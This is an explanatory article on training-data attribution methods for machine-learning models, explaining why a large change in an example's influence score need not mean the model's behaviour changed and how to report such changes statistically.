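# Does a large change in a training-data attribution score mean that a model's behaviour has changed?

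## What does an attribution score measure, and what can make it change?

Training-data attribution methods trace a machine-learning model's outputs back to the examples in its training set. They give each example a number, called its attribution score or influence score, which estimates how much that example changes a chosen output. The idea comes from statistics, where analysts in the 1970s wanted to find the outliers that shift a regression line. *Training Data Influence Analysis and Estimation* (Hammoudeh and Lowd, 2022) surveys how it spread to neural networks. Developers now use the scores to look for mislabelled or poisoned data and to work out why a model gave a particular answer.

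Suppose a developer trains a language model to reply "I don't know" when a question has no answer. The behaviour metric is the share of unanswerable questions to which the model gives this reply. To compute attribution scores, the developer chooses a query (the inputs whose outputs the scores explain) and a target quantity. Here the query is a set of unanswerable questions, and the target quantity is the average log-probability of "I don't know" on those questions. One training example, a question about a treaty that never existed, scores 0.002 in the first version of the model and 0.02 in the second.

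The score has risen tenfold, but this alone does not show that the second version relies on the example ten times as much, or that it abstains more often as a result. What the increase means depends on which quantity the scoring procedure estimates and how well it estimates it.

### The leave-one-out effect

Most attribution scores are estimates of a counterfactual: how would the output differ if the training set had lacked this example? For a training set $D$, an example $z$ and a target quantity $f$, the leave-one-out effect is

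$$\mathbb{E}[f(\text{trained on } D)] - \mathbb{E}[f(\text{trained on } D \text{ without } z)].$$

The average $\mathbb{E}$ is over seeds. A seed is the number that fixes a training run's random choices, such as the initial weights and the order of the data. A positive value means that including the example raises $f$. Hammoudeh and Lowd define the score for the loss and swap the two terms, so a positive value still marks a helpful example. Reliance is the wider term, which covers the same difference for a group of examples, and for behaviour as well as the target quantity.

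The average is needed because two runs on identical data give different models, so retraining once without $z$ mixes the effect of $z$ with random variation between runs. According to Hammoudeh and Lowd, estimating one example's effect to within a standard deviation of $\sigma$ takes on the order of $1/\sigma^2$ retrained models, so halving the error takes four times as many. *LoRIF* (2026) tested only 50 removed examples, on the small language model GPT2-small with 1,024 training sequences, but with 50 seeds for each condition it took 2,550 training runs. Enough runs can reveal the effect of removing a single example. In *Distributional Training Data Attribution* (2025), which used a small network on a regression dataset, the correlation between predicted and measured average outputs after single removals approached 90% as the number of seeds rose into the hundreds.

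Someone who has already released a model may care less about an example's average effect than about its effect on that model. An example can have a large effect in one run even if its average effect is close to zero. Ilyas and Engstrom (2025), in *MAGIC*, treat the effect on a single model as a separate problem. They fix the seed, so that the trained model depends only on the data, and then differentiate exactly through the whole training run. When they dropped random 1% subsets from the training data of an image classifier, their predictions of its losses correlated at 0.96 with the true losses, compared with 0.25 for the best earlier methods.

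When the training set contains near-copies of an example, a small leave-one-out effect also doesn't rule out that the model relies heavily on the group. Pruthi, Liu and colleagues (2020) point out in *Estimating Training Data Influence by Tracing Gradient Descent* that deleting one copy probably has no effect, even when the copies together are influential.

### The influence function

Estimators avoid the retraining. The best known is the influence function, which Koh and Liang (2017), in *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions*, brought from robust statistics into modern machine learning. For a general target quantity it reads

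$$\mathcal{I}(z) = -\,\nabla f^{\top}\, H^{-1}\, \nabla L(z).$$

The training gradient, $\nabla L(z)$, is the direction in the space of the model's weights along which the loss on $z$ rises fastest. Training on $z$ pushes the weights the opposite way, hence the minus sign. $H$ is the curvature of the average training loss around the current weights, and its inverse converts the push into a change in the weights. The same push moves the weights far in directions where the loss is nearly flat, but hardly at all where it curves steeply, because moving them there would quickly raise the loss on the other training examples. The query gradient, $\nabla f$, converts the change in the weights into a change in the target quantity, $f$. The product is the rate at which $f$ changes as $z$'s weight in the training loss increases.

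Each example in a set of $N$ has a weight of $1/N$ in the average loss, so removing $z$ amounts to changing its weight by $-1/N$. The predicted change in $f$ on removal is therefore $-\mathcal{I}(z)/N$. The leave-one-out effect is the value of $f$ with $z$ minus its value without $z$, so the estimate of that effect is $+\mathcal{I}(z)/N$. With $N = 20{,}000$ and $\mathcal{I}(z) = 40$, the formula predicts that removing $z$ lowers the log-probability by 0.002.

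Differences in convention alone can produce a spurious change in the score. Koh and Liang take the loss on a test point as the target, so a negative $\mathcal{I}$ marks a helpful example. Park, Georgiev and colleagues (2023), in *TRAK*, write the formula without the minus sign. Comparing scores without dividing them by the training set size can also hide a change. If the training set grows from 20,000 to 200,000 examples while $\mathcal{I}(z)$ stays at 40, the predicted effect of removing $z$ falls from 0.002 to 0.0002.

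The derivation assumes that training has reached the minimum of a strictly convex loss (one shaped like a single bowl). Logistic regression satisfies this assumption, and Koh and Liang used it to get the result that made the method popular. They trained a classifier on 55,000 images of handwritten digits and chose a test image that it misclassified. They then removed, one at a time, the 500 training images with the largest absolute scores and retrained after each removal. The predicted and actual changes in loss matched closely.

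They also tried a small convolutional network with 2,616 parameters, which had not converged. The curvature of its loss was not positive in every direction, so they added a constant to it (damping) to make the inversion stable. Over the 100 most influential images, the correlation was 0.86. This was an easier test than retraining from scratch, because after each removal they continued training from the existing weights for 30,000 steps. It measures the effect close to one solution, without averaging over seeds. For larger networks trained from scratch, agreement with retraining is often much worse.

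### TracIn, TRAK and datamodels

Pruthi and colleagues' TracIn does not use curvature. At each of several checkpoints (copies of the weights saved during training), it takes the dot product of the loss gradients for the training example $z$ and the query, multiplies it by the step size, and adds up the results. The sum approximates how much the training steps on $z$ reduced the query's loss between the start and end of training, which is different from estimating what would happen without $z$. In *ExPLAIND*, Eichin, Du and colleagues (2026) object that TracIn lacks a theoretical connection to the model's predictions, and they derive an exact way to divide a prediction into contributions from training examples, parameters and steps.

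TRAK replaces the network with a linear approximation around its trained weights and compresses the gradients by random projection. The result is a logistic regression, for which a good leave-one-out formula has existed for decades. Park and colleagues apply a simplified version of that formula, average over several models trained on random subsets of the data, and set the smallest scores to zero.

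Computing attribution scores with datamodels takes a lot of compute because it involves training many models. In *Datamodels*, Ilyas, Park and colleagues (2022) trained 300,000 image classifiers on random halves of the CIFAR-10 dataset. They then fitted a linear regression that predicts a model's output on one test image from which examples were in its training half. Each example's coefficient is its score. Because every model has its own random initialisation, the scores describe what the learning algorithm tends to do, not what any single model does.

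Any of these methods can also score a training example against itself. Hammoudeh and Lowd treat this score, called self-influence, as a measure of memorisation. Mislabelled examples tend to have high self-influence because little else in the data supports the wrong label. When Pruthi and colleagues mislabelled a tenth of the CIFAR-10 training images, more than 80% of those images were in the first fifth of TracIn's self-influence ranking, compared with less than half for the two rival methods.

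The usual check on an attribution method's accuracy is the linear datamodeling score, which Park and colleagues introduced alongside TRAK. They drew 100 random halves of the training set, trained five models on each, and recorded the five models' average output on each test example. The attribution method's prediction for each half is the sum of the scores of the examples in it. The linear datamodeling score is the rank correlation between these predictions and the recorded outputs, averaged over test examples.

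Five models per subset are not always enough to measure an attribution method's accuracy well. *Efficient and Accurate Causal Validation of Training Data Attribution* (Vary, Mousavi-Hosseini and Grosse, 2026) shows that noise from the seeds divides a Pearson correlation by $\sqrt{1+\lambda/R}$, where $R$ is the number of seeds per subset and $\lambda$ is the variance due to seeds divided by the variance due to data. The estimated $\lambda$ is 3.43 for an image classifier on CIFAR-10, 0.39 for the language model GPT-2 on a set of Wikipedia articles, and 0.19 for the language model BERT on a question-answering task. With five seeds, this noise makes a method look less accurate than it is, lowering the correlation by nearly a quarter when $\lambda$ is 3.43 and by about 2% when it is 0.19.

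A more serious limitation for interpreting a tenfold rise is that the linear datamodeling score depends only on ranks, which stay the same when every attribution score is multiplied by ten. An estimator could do equally well on this check for both versions of a model and still inflate every attribution score tenfold in the second. Correct scale can't be assumed either. Ilyas and Engstrom had to rescale the earlier methods' predictions to the right variance before plotting them beside the true losses.

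### Three parts of a score, and of a change

A score has three components:

$$\text{estimated score} = \text{true effect} + \text{systematic error} + \text{random error}.$$

The true effect is the leave-one-out effect defined above. Systematic error is the gap between that effect and the estimator's average output over many seeds, and random error is the part that averaging removes. Vary and colleagues separate attribution scores into mean and noise in the same way. They trace the noise to the particular trained model the estimator uses and to random steps inside the estimator, such as TRAK's projections. If the question is about one specific run, the true effect includes that run's departure from the average effect.

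Subtracting the first version's score from the second's gives the corresponding statement about a change:

$$\Delta\,\text{score} = \Delta\,\text{true effect} + \Delta\,\text{systematic error} + \Delta\,\text{random error}.$$

In the abstention example, the score rose by 0.018. The true effect may have risen by 0.018, or it may just as well have been 0.010 in both versions, with a total error of −0.008 in the first and +0.010 in the second. We can't tell these cases apart from the two scores alone. The change in the score is the change in the true effect plus the change in the total error, but the ratio of the scores can't be split up this way. This is one reason why "tenfold" is a poor summary when the earlier score is close to zero.

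Systematic error cancels only if it is the same in both versions, and there is little reason to expect that in general. The error of an influence function depends on the curvature around the weights, on the damping and on how far training was from converging, and a new version can differ in all of these. The estimator may also approximate something other than the leave-one-out effect. *Data Attribution in Adaptive Learning* (2026) urges researchers to separate the target from its approximation, and cites work by Bae and colleagues in which practical influence-function calculations do not track leave-one-out retraining but a different quantity.

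Attribution scores measure a model's behaviour only indirectly. Gradient-based estimators need a differentiable target, as Kowal, Paulo and colleagues (2026) state in *Concept Influence*. To find out what their retrained models actually do, they have a second language model grade the replies for traits such as sycophancy. They also cite a finding by Li and colleagues that large influence scores can go with negligible changes in a language model's semantic behaviour. Datamodels don't need gradients, but Ilyas and colleagues still chose not to use plain correctness as the target, partly because a right-or-wrong outcome discards the model's confidence. They used the margin between the correct class and its nearest rival instead.

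In the abstention example, an effect of 0.02 on the log-probability multiplies the probability by about 1.02. If the model gives "I don't know" a probability of 0.40 on some question, it would have given about 0.392 without the training example. A model that always outputs its most likely reply would change its answer only if "I don't know" was barely ahead of the next most likely reply. So even if the whole rise in the score were real, the abstention rate might not change.

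### What may differ between two scores

Whether a change in reliance is even a candidate explanation depends on what differed between the two computations.

- If only the seed differs, average reliance cannot have changed, since its definition already averages over seeds. The effect in the particular run may have. *f-INE* (2025) shows influence scores that are inconsistent from seed to seed.
- If only the estimator's settings differ, the model is the same and so is its reliance on every example. The whole change is error or a change of units. TracIn adds its terms up over checkpoints, so going from one checkpoint to ten can raise a score roughly tenfold by construction.
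- If the checkpoint differs, reliance may really have changed. Hoogland (2025), in *Influence Dynamics and Stagewise Data Attribution*, predicts sign flips and sharp peaks in influence as a network passes from one stage of learning to the next. The curvature and gradients will have changed too, however, and *From Reweighting to Rewriting* (2026) avoids comparing scores across checkpoints on the ground that they describe different local problems. The distance between checkpoints makes a difference. In *Measuring Task-Agnostic Training Data Influence Across Language Model Pretraining* (2026), moving the reference point from step 143,000 to step 140,000 left the ranking of examples almost intact (a rank correlation of 0.997), whereas much earlier reference points gave markedly different rankings.
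- If the training data differ, reliance on an example can change although the example itself is identical. Adding near-copies tends to lower its leave-one-out effect and deleting them tends to raise it.
- If the query differs, the two scores refer to different outputs. A larger score then means, at most, that the example matters more for the second set of questions than for the first, and a single unchanged model can produce that result.

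Successive versions of a real model usually differ in several of these respects at once. In the abstention example, a developer who added data and retrained from scratch has changed the training set and the seed, and has probably stopped training at a different point. Recomputing both scores with identical queries and estimator settings removes two of the five possible differences with little effort. Separating the effects of the other three generally requires more training runs.

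## Why can a score grow tenfold when almost nothing has changed?

A score has grown tenfold when the later score is ten times the earlier one, called the baseline. This ratio doesn't depend on how large the scores are, so a rise from 0.0002 to 0.002 and a rise from 0.2 to 2 are both tenfold, although the second is a thousand times larger. When the baseline is close to zero, a tiny error in either score can produce a huge ratio.

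Suppose the scores are estimated leave-one-out effects on a log-probability, measured in nats (the unit of natural logarithms), and each has a random error with a standard deviation of 0.001. The actual spread depends on the seed and the estimator's settings. If the errors are independent, the difference between two scores has a standard error of 0.001 × √2, or about 0.0014.

One training example's score rises tenfold, from 0.0002 to 0.0020, but the difference of 0.0018 is only about 1.3 standard errors. Noise alone would produce a difference at least this large about one time in five. Another example's score rises by only 50%, from 0.050 to 0.075, so it would rank below the first by relative change, but its difference of 0.025 is about 18 standard errors, far too large for noise to explain.

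Attribution scores can also be negative, which makes ratios harder to read. If a score falls from −0.001 to −0.010, the ratio is 10, which looks like an increase. If it rises from −0.001 to 0.009, the usual formula for percentage change gives −1,000%. Dividing by the absolute value of the baseline corrects the sign, but the change is still 1,000% because the denominator is just as small.

### How often noise alone gives a tenfold change

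Take a training example with no true influence in either version of a model. Both of its scores are pure noise, and we can treat them as independent normal errors with mean zero and equal spread. Plot the baseline score on the horizontal axis and the later score on the vertical axis. The point is equally likely to lie in any direction from the origin. The ratio of the scores is the slope of the line from the origin to the point, and its size exceeds 10 when that line is within arctan(0.1), about 5.7°, of the vertical. Counting both sides of the vertical, above and below the origin, four such angles fit into the full circle, so

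$$P(|\text{ratio}| > 10) = \frac{4\arctan(0.1)}{2\pi} = \frac{2}{\pi}\arctan(0.1) \approx 6.3\%.$$

Among 10,000 training examples with no true influence, about 630 would therefore have scores that appear to grow at least tenfold in size. Half of these scores would also change sign. By symmetry, about 630 other scores would appear to shrink to a tenth of their earlier size or less.

The formula does not include the standard deviation of the noise, so a more precise estimator shrinks both scores in proportion without changing the distribution of their ratio. Doubling the standard deviation of only the later scores raises the probability from 6.3% to 12.6%.

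With equal spreads, the ratio follows the standard Cauchy distribution, whose tails are so heavy that it has no mean or variance. Franz (2007) explains in *Ratios* that the average of many independent Cauchy values has the same distribution as a single one, so an analyst would learn no more from averaging an example's fold change over 100 pairs of training runs than from one pair. Averaging the scores first and then dividing is better. This doesn't help if the true effect is zero in both versions, but if the baseline effect is not zero, its average gets close to the true value and the ratio becomes usable.

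### Fieller's interval

An analyst who reports a ratio can attach a confidence interval to it. The classic method, which Fieller published in 1940, tests every candidate value of the ratio in turn. Call the baseline score $x$, the later score $y$ and the candidate ratio $\rho$. If $\rho$ is correct, $y - \rho x$ has a mean of zero. For independent errors with standard deviations $\sigma_x$ and $\sigma_y$, the test statistic is

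$$T(\rho) = \frac{y - \rho x}{\sqrt{\sigma_y^2 + \rho^2\sigma_x^2}}.$$

When the standard deviations are known, the 95% confidence set contains every $\rho$ for which $T(\rho)$ lies between −1.96 and 1.96.

For the rise from 0.050 to 0.075, the 95% confidence set for the ratio runs from 1.43 to 1.57. A set like this is bounded only if the baseline score differs significantly from zero, here by more than 1.96 standard deviations. Otherwise the data are compatible with a denominator arbitrarily close to zero, and so with arbitrarily large ratios. For the rise from 0.0002 to 0.0020, the set contains every number except those between about −0.33 and 0.12, so the data are compatible with no change (a ratio of 1), a thousandfold rise or a reversal of sign. If the later score had been slightly smaller, the set would have contained every number.

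*A Geometric Approach to Confidence Sets for Ratios* (2007) notes that people often find unbounded confidence sets counter-intuitive. But it also cites a result by Gleser and Hwang that if a method never gives an unbounded interval, its true confidence level can be arbitrarily far from the stated level. The delta method, which replaces the ratio with a linear approximation, has this problem. It agrees with Fieller's interval for the rise from 0.050 to 0.075, but for the rise from 0.0002 to 0.0020 it gives −88 to 108 and so wrongly rules out larger ratios. Reporting only the ratios with bounded intervals is not safe either, because the confidence level among those reported can be arbitrarily low.

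The ratio between two scores can be very uncertain even when the rise is clear. The score for the training example about a treaty that never existed rose from 0.002 to 0.02. With the same noise of 0.001 per score, the difference is 0.018, with a 95% interval of 0.015 to 0.021. Fieller's interval for the ratio runs from about 5 to 500, and it is bounded only because the baseline is just far enough from zero. The score has certainly risen, by an amount known to within about 15%, but there is little basis for calling the rise tenfold.

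### Picking out the largest changes

Analysts usually score thousands of training examples and look at the ones whose scores changed most. An example can be in that group because its true change is large or because errors happened to push its two scores apart, so the changes in the group are exaggerated on average. With 10,000 examples, no true changes and the same noise as before, the largest rise would be about 0.0054 on average, nearly four standard errors. If the analyst recomputed both scores for that example with independent errors, the expected rise would be zero.

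This is regression to the mean, and it also affects lists that contain real changes. Suppose the true changes follow a normal distribution with mean zero and standard deviation $\tau$, and each measured difference has a standard error of $s$. The expected true change, given a measured difference $d$, is

$$d \times \frac{\tau^2}{\tau^2 + s^2}.$$

With $\tau = 0.001$ and $s = 0.0014$, the factor is one third, so a measured rise of 0.006 would average about 0.002 when remeasured.

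Keeping only statistically significant changes makes the exaggeration worse. *The Significance Filter, the Winner's Curse and the Need to Shrink* (2020) explains that an otherwise unbiased estimate is biased away from zero if we keep it only when it is significant, especially when the true effect is small compared with the standard error. If the true change is 0.001 and the standard error is 0.0014, only differences beyond 0.0028 are significant, so every significant result overstates the size of the change at least 2.8 times. *The statistical properties of RCTs and a proposal for shrinkage* (2020) finds the same problem in randomised controlled trials, where a significant result from a trial with median power exaggerates the effect by a factor of 2.9 on average.

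Selecting by ratio also favours examples whose baseline score was, by chance, measured too close to zero. Both scores need to be remeasured, because recomputing only the later one keeps the same baseline as the denominator, and the ratio may stay large.

### Normalised scores

Some attribution methods have a division built into the score itself. The reason is that plain influence functions tend to return the same few outliers for many different queries. Barshan, Brunet and Dziugaite (2020), in *RelatIF*, therefore divide an example's influence by a measure of its effect on the model as a whole. One version uses the size of the change it causes in the weights. The other uses the square root of its self-influence:

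$$\text{relative influence} = \frac{\mathcal{I}(z, \text{query})}{\sqrt{\mathcal{I}(z, z)}}.$$

Relative influence works well for choosing examples to explain a prediction. On a small image classifier, Barshan and colleagues listed the five most helpful training images for each of 10,000 test images. Plain influence selected only 4,869 different training images, while relative influence selected more than 26,000. They also retrained a logistic regression after removing the top example for each of 100 test images. Removing the examples chosen by relative influence changed the test loss almost as much as removing those chosen by plain influence (about 0.0085 on average, compared with 0.0106), but moved the weights only a tenth as far.

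These comparisons were all within a single model. Between two models, the denominator can change as well. A model that fits a training example better usually has a smaller loss gradient on it, and so a smaller self-influence. Suppose the example's influence on the query falls from 0.010 to 0.002, while the square root of its self-influence falls from 0.5 to 0.01. Its relative influence then rises tenfold, from 0.02 to 0.2, even though its influence has fallen by four-fifths.

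Current methods for language models often scale both the training gradient and the query gradient to unit length, so the score is a cosine similarity. *Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining* (2024) does this to reduce the effect of outliers with large gradients, and *Influcoder* (2026) gives a similar reason. A cosine measures how closely two gradients align and is not in units of log-probability. If it rises from 0.004 to 0.04, the score has grown tenfold, but the gradients are still almost perpendicular.

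Normalising also amplifies errors in short vectors. *Why Does Train-Validation Separation Emerge?* (2026), which studies gradients during fine-tuning, shows that dividing vectors of non-negative numbers by their sums can increase an error by a factor of up to $2/m$ if the sums are at least $m$. The paper's code adds a small constant to the denominator, and the analysis excludes cases where the sum is no larger than that constant.

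The coefficient of variation, which is meant to measure instability, has the same weakness. It is the standard deviation of a score across runs divided by the absolute value of its mean. Two scores with a standard deviation of 0.001 are equally noisy, but the coefficient is 2% if the mean is 0.05 and 1,000% if the mean is 0.0001. A few examples with means near zero can therefore dominate an average of the coefficient over a dataset, such as the one in *f-INE*.

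### What to report instead

Several other measures avoid an unstable ratio, at different costs. Applied to the two rises from the start of this section, they give:

| Measure | 0.0002 to 0.0020 | 0.050 to 0.075 |
|---|---|---|
| Ratio | 10 | 1.5 |
| Difference, in nats | 0.0018 | 0.025 |
| Difference in standard errors | 1.3 | 18 |
| Difference divided by (size of baseline + 0.001) | 1.5 | 0.49 |
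| Difference divided by (size of baseline + 0.005) | 0.35 | 0.45 |
| Shrunken difference, in nats, with τ = 0.001 | 0.0006 | 0.008 |

The plain difference between the two scores is the easiest to interpret because it is in the units of the target quantity. But it requires scores on the correct scale, and *Distributional Training Data Attribution* reports that influence functions with approximate curvature often get the scale wrong by a large factor. A ratio has the advantage of cancelling this factor, but only if the factor is the same for both versions.

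Measuring a difference in standard errors accounts for noise, but estimating the noise requires repeated runs. Biologists who measure gene expression have dealt with noisy ratios for decades. Tusher, Tibshirani and Chu (2001), in *Significance analysis of microarrays applied to the ionizing radiation response*, compared the activity of 6,800 genes in irradiated and unirradiated human cells. Their software had assigned negative levels to 24% of the genes, so they raised every level below 10 to 10 in order to compute ratios. They estimated that 81% of the genes that appeared to change at least twofold were false positives. When they required at least a fourfold change, the estimate was 84%. Most genes had low activity, where noise was large compared with the signal.

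Tusher and colleagues' own method, SAM, divides the difference by the standard deviation of that gene's repeated measurements. With only four measurements per condition, this standard deviation can be close to zero by chance, so a small difference can again produce a large score. They therefore added a constant to the standard deviation. At one threshold, SAM selected 46 genes with an estimated false-positive rate of 18%, which rose to 28% without the constant. An analyst with three or four seeds per model version would need a similar safeguard.

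A large standardised difference can be unimportant. With enough seeds, even a rise of 0.00001 nats would be many standard errors. Love, Huber and Anders (2014), in *Moderated estimation of fold change and dispersion for RNA-seq data with DESeq2*, make this point about genes and let users test whether a change exceeds a minimum size they consider meaningful. Standard errors from repeated runs also do not measure systematic error.

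Adding a constant to the baseline is simple, but the choice of constant can change which example ranks first. In the table, 0.001 puts the first example well ahead and 0.005 puts the second ahead. Love and colleagues object that a fixed constant corrects only for low values, not for how noisy a particular gene is or how many samples there are. For attribution scores, the constant must be added to the absolute value of the baseline, since adding 0.005 to −0.005 would give a denominator of zero.

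Shrinkage moves each estimate towards zero, and moves it further when the data provide little information about it. The program DESeq2 first estimates the logarithm of every gene's fold change, then fits a normal distribution centred on zero to these estimates and uses it as a prior for a second round of estimates. Love and colleagues, who developed the program, tested it by splitting a mouse dataset into two halves. Without shrinkage, 21 of the 100 genes with the largest fold changes in the first half were also in the top 100 in the second, and with shrinkage, 81 were. Negative attribution scores have no logarithm, but the formula for regression to the mean applies the same idea to differences.

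Shrinkage also biases estimates towards zero, and this bias becomes serious when the prior is wrong. *Transcription dosage compensation does not occur in Down syndrome* describes a case. People with Down syndrome have three copies of chromosome 21, so its genes would be expected to show about 1.5 times their usual activity. DESeq2's prior assumes that fold changes centre on 1, and shrinkage made some of these genes look as if the cells were compensating for the extra copy. Similarly, in the table, a prior with $\tau = 0.001$ cuts the second example's rise from 0.025 to 0.008, although the unshrunk rise is 18 standard errors. *Breaking the Winner's Curse with Bayesian Hybrid Shrinkage* (2026) finds that shrinking all estimates towards a common value becomes too aggressive as the true effects grow.

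For a single training example, the best default is to report the difference in nats with its standard error. Shrinkage is more useful for ranking thousands of examples, as long as the analyst checks whether the prior fits the largest changes.

### When small effects matter

Small effects can add up, so judging each change by its absolute size may miss a large combined effect. If the effect of each of 1,000 training examples rises by 0.0018 nats and the effects are additive, their total rises by 1.8 nats, enough to multiply the probability of a reply by about six. In one of the *f-INE* experiments, adding a group of 50 biased instructions to the fine-tuning data increased a language model's negative responses about Joe Biden by 40%.

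The group's total change is the sum of its examples' absolute differences, so the ratios don't affect it. Grouping can also make the change easier to detect. If the examples' errors are independent, the standard error of the total is only 0.045 nats, so the group's change is about 40 standard errors even though each example's is 1.3. But scores computed from the same trained model may share errors, and if the errors move entirely together, the total is still only 1.3 standard errors from zero. The analyst must also choose the group without looking at the changes, because picking the 1,000 largest rises from 10,000 examples with no true change would give a total of about 2.5 nats from noise alone.

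A small effect can also matter if the model is close to a decision threshold. Suppose a model always gives its most likely reply, and a training example adds 0.0018 nats to the log-probability of "I don't know". If the rival reply's log-probability stays the same, the answer changes only on questions where "I don't know" would otherwise trail by less than 0.0018 nats. That would be about one question in 2,200 if the gaps between the two replies were spread evenly from −2 to 2 nats. On those questions, the answer would change whether the example's effect rose tenfold, from 0.0002 to 0.0020, or by less than 2%, from 0.1000 to 0.1018.

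## How much do scores vary when only the seed or the estimator's settings change?

An attribution score can change even when the training data stay the same. Retraining the model with a different seed produces different weights and different scores. Recomputing a score with the same weights can also give a different number, because the estimator samples at random or because someone has changed one of its settings.

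### Retraining with a different seed

*A Bayesian Approach To Analysing Training Data Attribution In Deep Learning* (Nguyen, Seo and Oh, 2023) treats a trained model as one draw from the distribution of models that the same data could produce, so the leave-one-out effect on a test example's loss also has a distribution. The paper examines how often the mean of this effect is large relative to its spread.

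Answering this for every pair of training and test examples takes a lot of retraining, so they used tiny datasets. One had 150 training and 900 test images of three handwritten digits (135,000 pairs), and the other had 500 training and 500 test images from CIFAR-10 (250,000 pairs). They trained a small convolutional network with ten seeds and saved the weights after each of the last five epochs (passes through the data), giving 50 sets of weights. They repeated this with each training image left out in turn.

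Their measure of noise is the p-value from a t-test of whether the mean effect is zero. A higher p-value means that noise is more dominant. They computed it for the true effect and for three estimators, and averaged it over all pairs:

| What varied | Dataset | Leave-one-out effect | Influence function | Gradient dot product | Gradient cosine |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Initial weights | Digits | 0.331 | 0.352 | 0.363 | 0.003 |
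| Initial weights | CIFAR-10 | 0.692 | 0.575 | 0.587 | 0.356 |
| Batch order | Digits | 0.025 | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 |
| Batch order | CIFAR-10 | 0.487 | 0.484 | 0.517 | 0.236 |

(Elsewhere the paper gives the last leave-one-out value as 0.623 instead of 0.487.) The initial weights were the larger source of noise. When they were fixed, almost every training digit had a consistent effect on every test digit. On CIFAR-10 the effects were noisy whether or not the initial weights were fixed.

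Larger models gave noisier effects. On the digits, with only the batch order varying, the average p-value rose from 0.025 for the two-layer network to 0.370 for a three-layer network and 0.786 for a vision transformer. The three-layer network and the transformer each had about 600,000 trainable weights, so Nguyen and colleagues attribute the difference between them to the complexity of the whole model. But the transformer started from pretrained weights, which may also have made any one of the 150 images matter less. Training set size had no simple effect in the small experiments. With the full 60,000 digits, the average p-value was 0.761 over a sample of 1,000 pairs.

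These average p-values are better for comparing conditions than for judging significance. In a calibrated test, pairs with no effect would average 0.5 and real effects would lower the average, so 0.692 suggests that the test overstates the uncertainty in the mean. This is probably because the models trained with and without an image started from the same initial weights. Much of the noise they share cancels out of the mean effect, but the test compares every model in one group with every model in the other, so its variance still includes that noise. Treating these 2,500 comparisons as independent has the opposite effect and understates the uncertainty.

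Pairs with little noise were rare but appeared in every experiment with a convolutional network. Nguyen and colleagues recommend trusting attribution scores only for such pairs. An analyst may be able to find them without removing any examples, because the spread of the scores across runs correlated well with the spread of the true effects for influence functions and gradient dot products. But the average scores did not correlate with the average true effects.

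### Averaging over hundreds of runs

*Distributional Training Data Attribution* reaches a more hopeful conclusion about leave-one-out effects. Its correlation of nearly 90%, reached with hundreds of seeds, came from a network with three hidden layers that predicts concrete strength from eight inputs. When the researchers compared their predictions with the outputs of individual retrained models instead of averages, the correlation was close to zero. They chose the seeds for the original and retrained models independently, so the high correlation does not depend on shared random choices.

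Both findings can hold because an example's effect can be far too small to see in one run and still have a stable, predictable average. Removing one example changes the output much less than removing half the dataset, so $\lambda$, the ratio of seed variance to data variance in the formula from Vary and colleagues, is much larger for single examples than for random halves. If $\lambda$ were 100, even a perfect predictor of the average effects would have a correlation of about 0.10 with the results of single runs, 0.30 with averages over ten seeds, 0.71 with averages over 100 and 0.91 with averages over 500.

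Some of the poor agreement between estimators and true effects in the ten-seed experiments may therefore come from noisy measurements. Nguyen and colleagues have another explanation, which is compatible with this one. Their estimators correlated considerably with the effect of one additional training step on an example. This suggests that the estimators describe a small local change to the finished model, while leave-one-out retraining can change the whole course of training.

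The concrete experiment supports influence functions only indirectly. Its predictions came from unrolled differentiation, which, like MAGIC, differentiates through the training run. On the same dataset, predictions from influence functions correlated at about 90% with those from unrolled differentiation late in training.

Averaging over seeds takes many retrained models, because the number needed grows as $1/\sigma^2$, where $\sigma$ is the error the analyst will accept. Suppose the log-probability of "I don't know" varies between seeds with a standard deviation of 0.05 nats, and a developer wants to know one example's effect to within 0.001 nats. That takes about 5,000 runs with the example and 5,000 without it. The runs on the full data can be reused for every example, but measuring 20,000 examples would still take about 100 million runs.

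Changing the training data can also change how much predictions vary from run to run, which an average doesn't show. In a one-dimensional regression task in *Distributional Training Data Attribution*, removing one training point changed the average prediction only modestly but made predictions vary much more between runs. The researchers also ranked random subsets of the concrete data by how much they changed the mean, and again by how much they changed the variance. The top tenths of the two rankings shared only 8% of their subsets. For handwritten digits, the overlap was 11%. A developer who changes the training data therefore can't assume that the noise measured for the first version of a model applies to the second.

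### Recomputing the score on the same model

Changing the damping constant can raise a score nearly tenfold without any change to the model. In a direction where the loss has curvature $h$, an influence function divides the product of the two gradients by $h$ plus the damping constant. On the same dataset of iris flowers, *Influence Functions in Deep Learning Are Fragile* (Basu, Pope and Feizi, 2020) used a constant of 0.001 and *Revisiting the Fragility of Influence Functions* (Epifano, Ramachandran and colleagues, 2023) used 0.01. If $h$ is much smaller than both constants, the result is nearly ten times larger with 0.001 than with 0.01.

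Lowering the damping term from 0.01 to 0.001 multiplies a direction's contribution by 0.0101/0.0011, or about 9.2, where the curvature is 0.0001, but increases it by less than 1% where the curvature is 1. Scores therefore grow far more for training examples whose gradients lie mostly in flat directions, so the ranking of examples can change along with the size of their scores.

Basu and colleagues tested how well influence functions agree with retraining, not whether scores repeat, but some of their comparisons leave the model unchanged. One compares methods for applying the inverse of the curvature, which takes too much computation to calculate exactly for large networks. On the iris data, where they could calculate it exactly, a random approximation (stochastic estimation) gave slightly lower rank correlations with retraining than the exact calculation did, and the gap was wider for deeper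 networks.

Accuracy also varied widely depending on which test image was the query. For LeNet, an early convolutional network, the correlation on handwritten digits was 0.83 for the test image with the highest loss but 0.28 for one with a median loss. For a smaller network with about 2,600 parameters, rank correlations ranged from 0.38 to 0.92 across test images. An analyst who validates an estimator on one query therefore can't assume it is equally accurate on another.

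In the same small network, correlations with retraining were clearly lower for 100 training images at the 30th percentile of the scores than for the 100 highest-scoring images.

Other comparisons involve different models:

- Weight decay, a penalty on large weights during training, made a big difference on the iris data. The rank correlation was 0.97 with it and 0.51 without it. But on CIFAR-10, the 18-layer network ResNet-18 did better without it (0.69 compared with 0.42, for the test image with the highest loss).
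- Widening a one-hidden-layer network from 8 to 50 units lowered the rank correlation from 0.82 to 0.56.
- Accuracy also fell with depth. On handwritten digits, the rank correlation for the highest-loss test image was 0.87 for the smallest network, 0.51 for LeNet and 0.22 for the 50-layer ResNet-50.

If a new version of a model has more layers or a different weight decay, its attribution scores may therefore have a different systematic error, even if the developer computes both versions' scores with the same settings.

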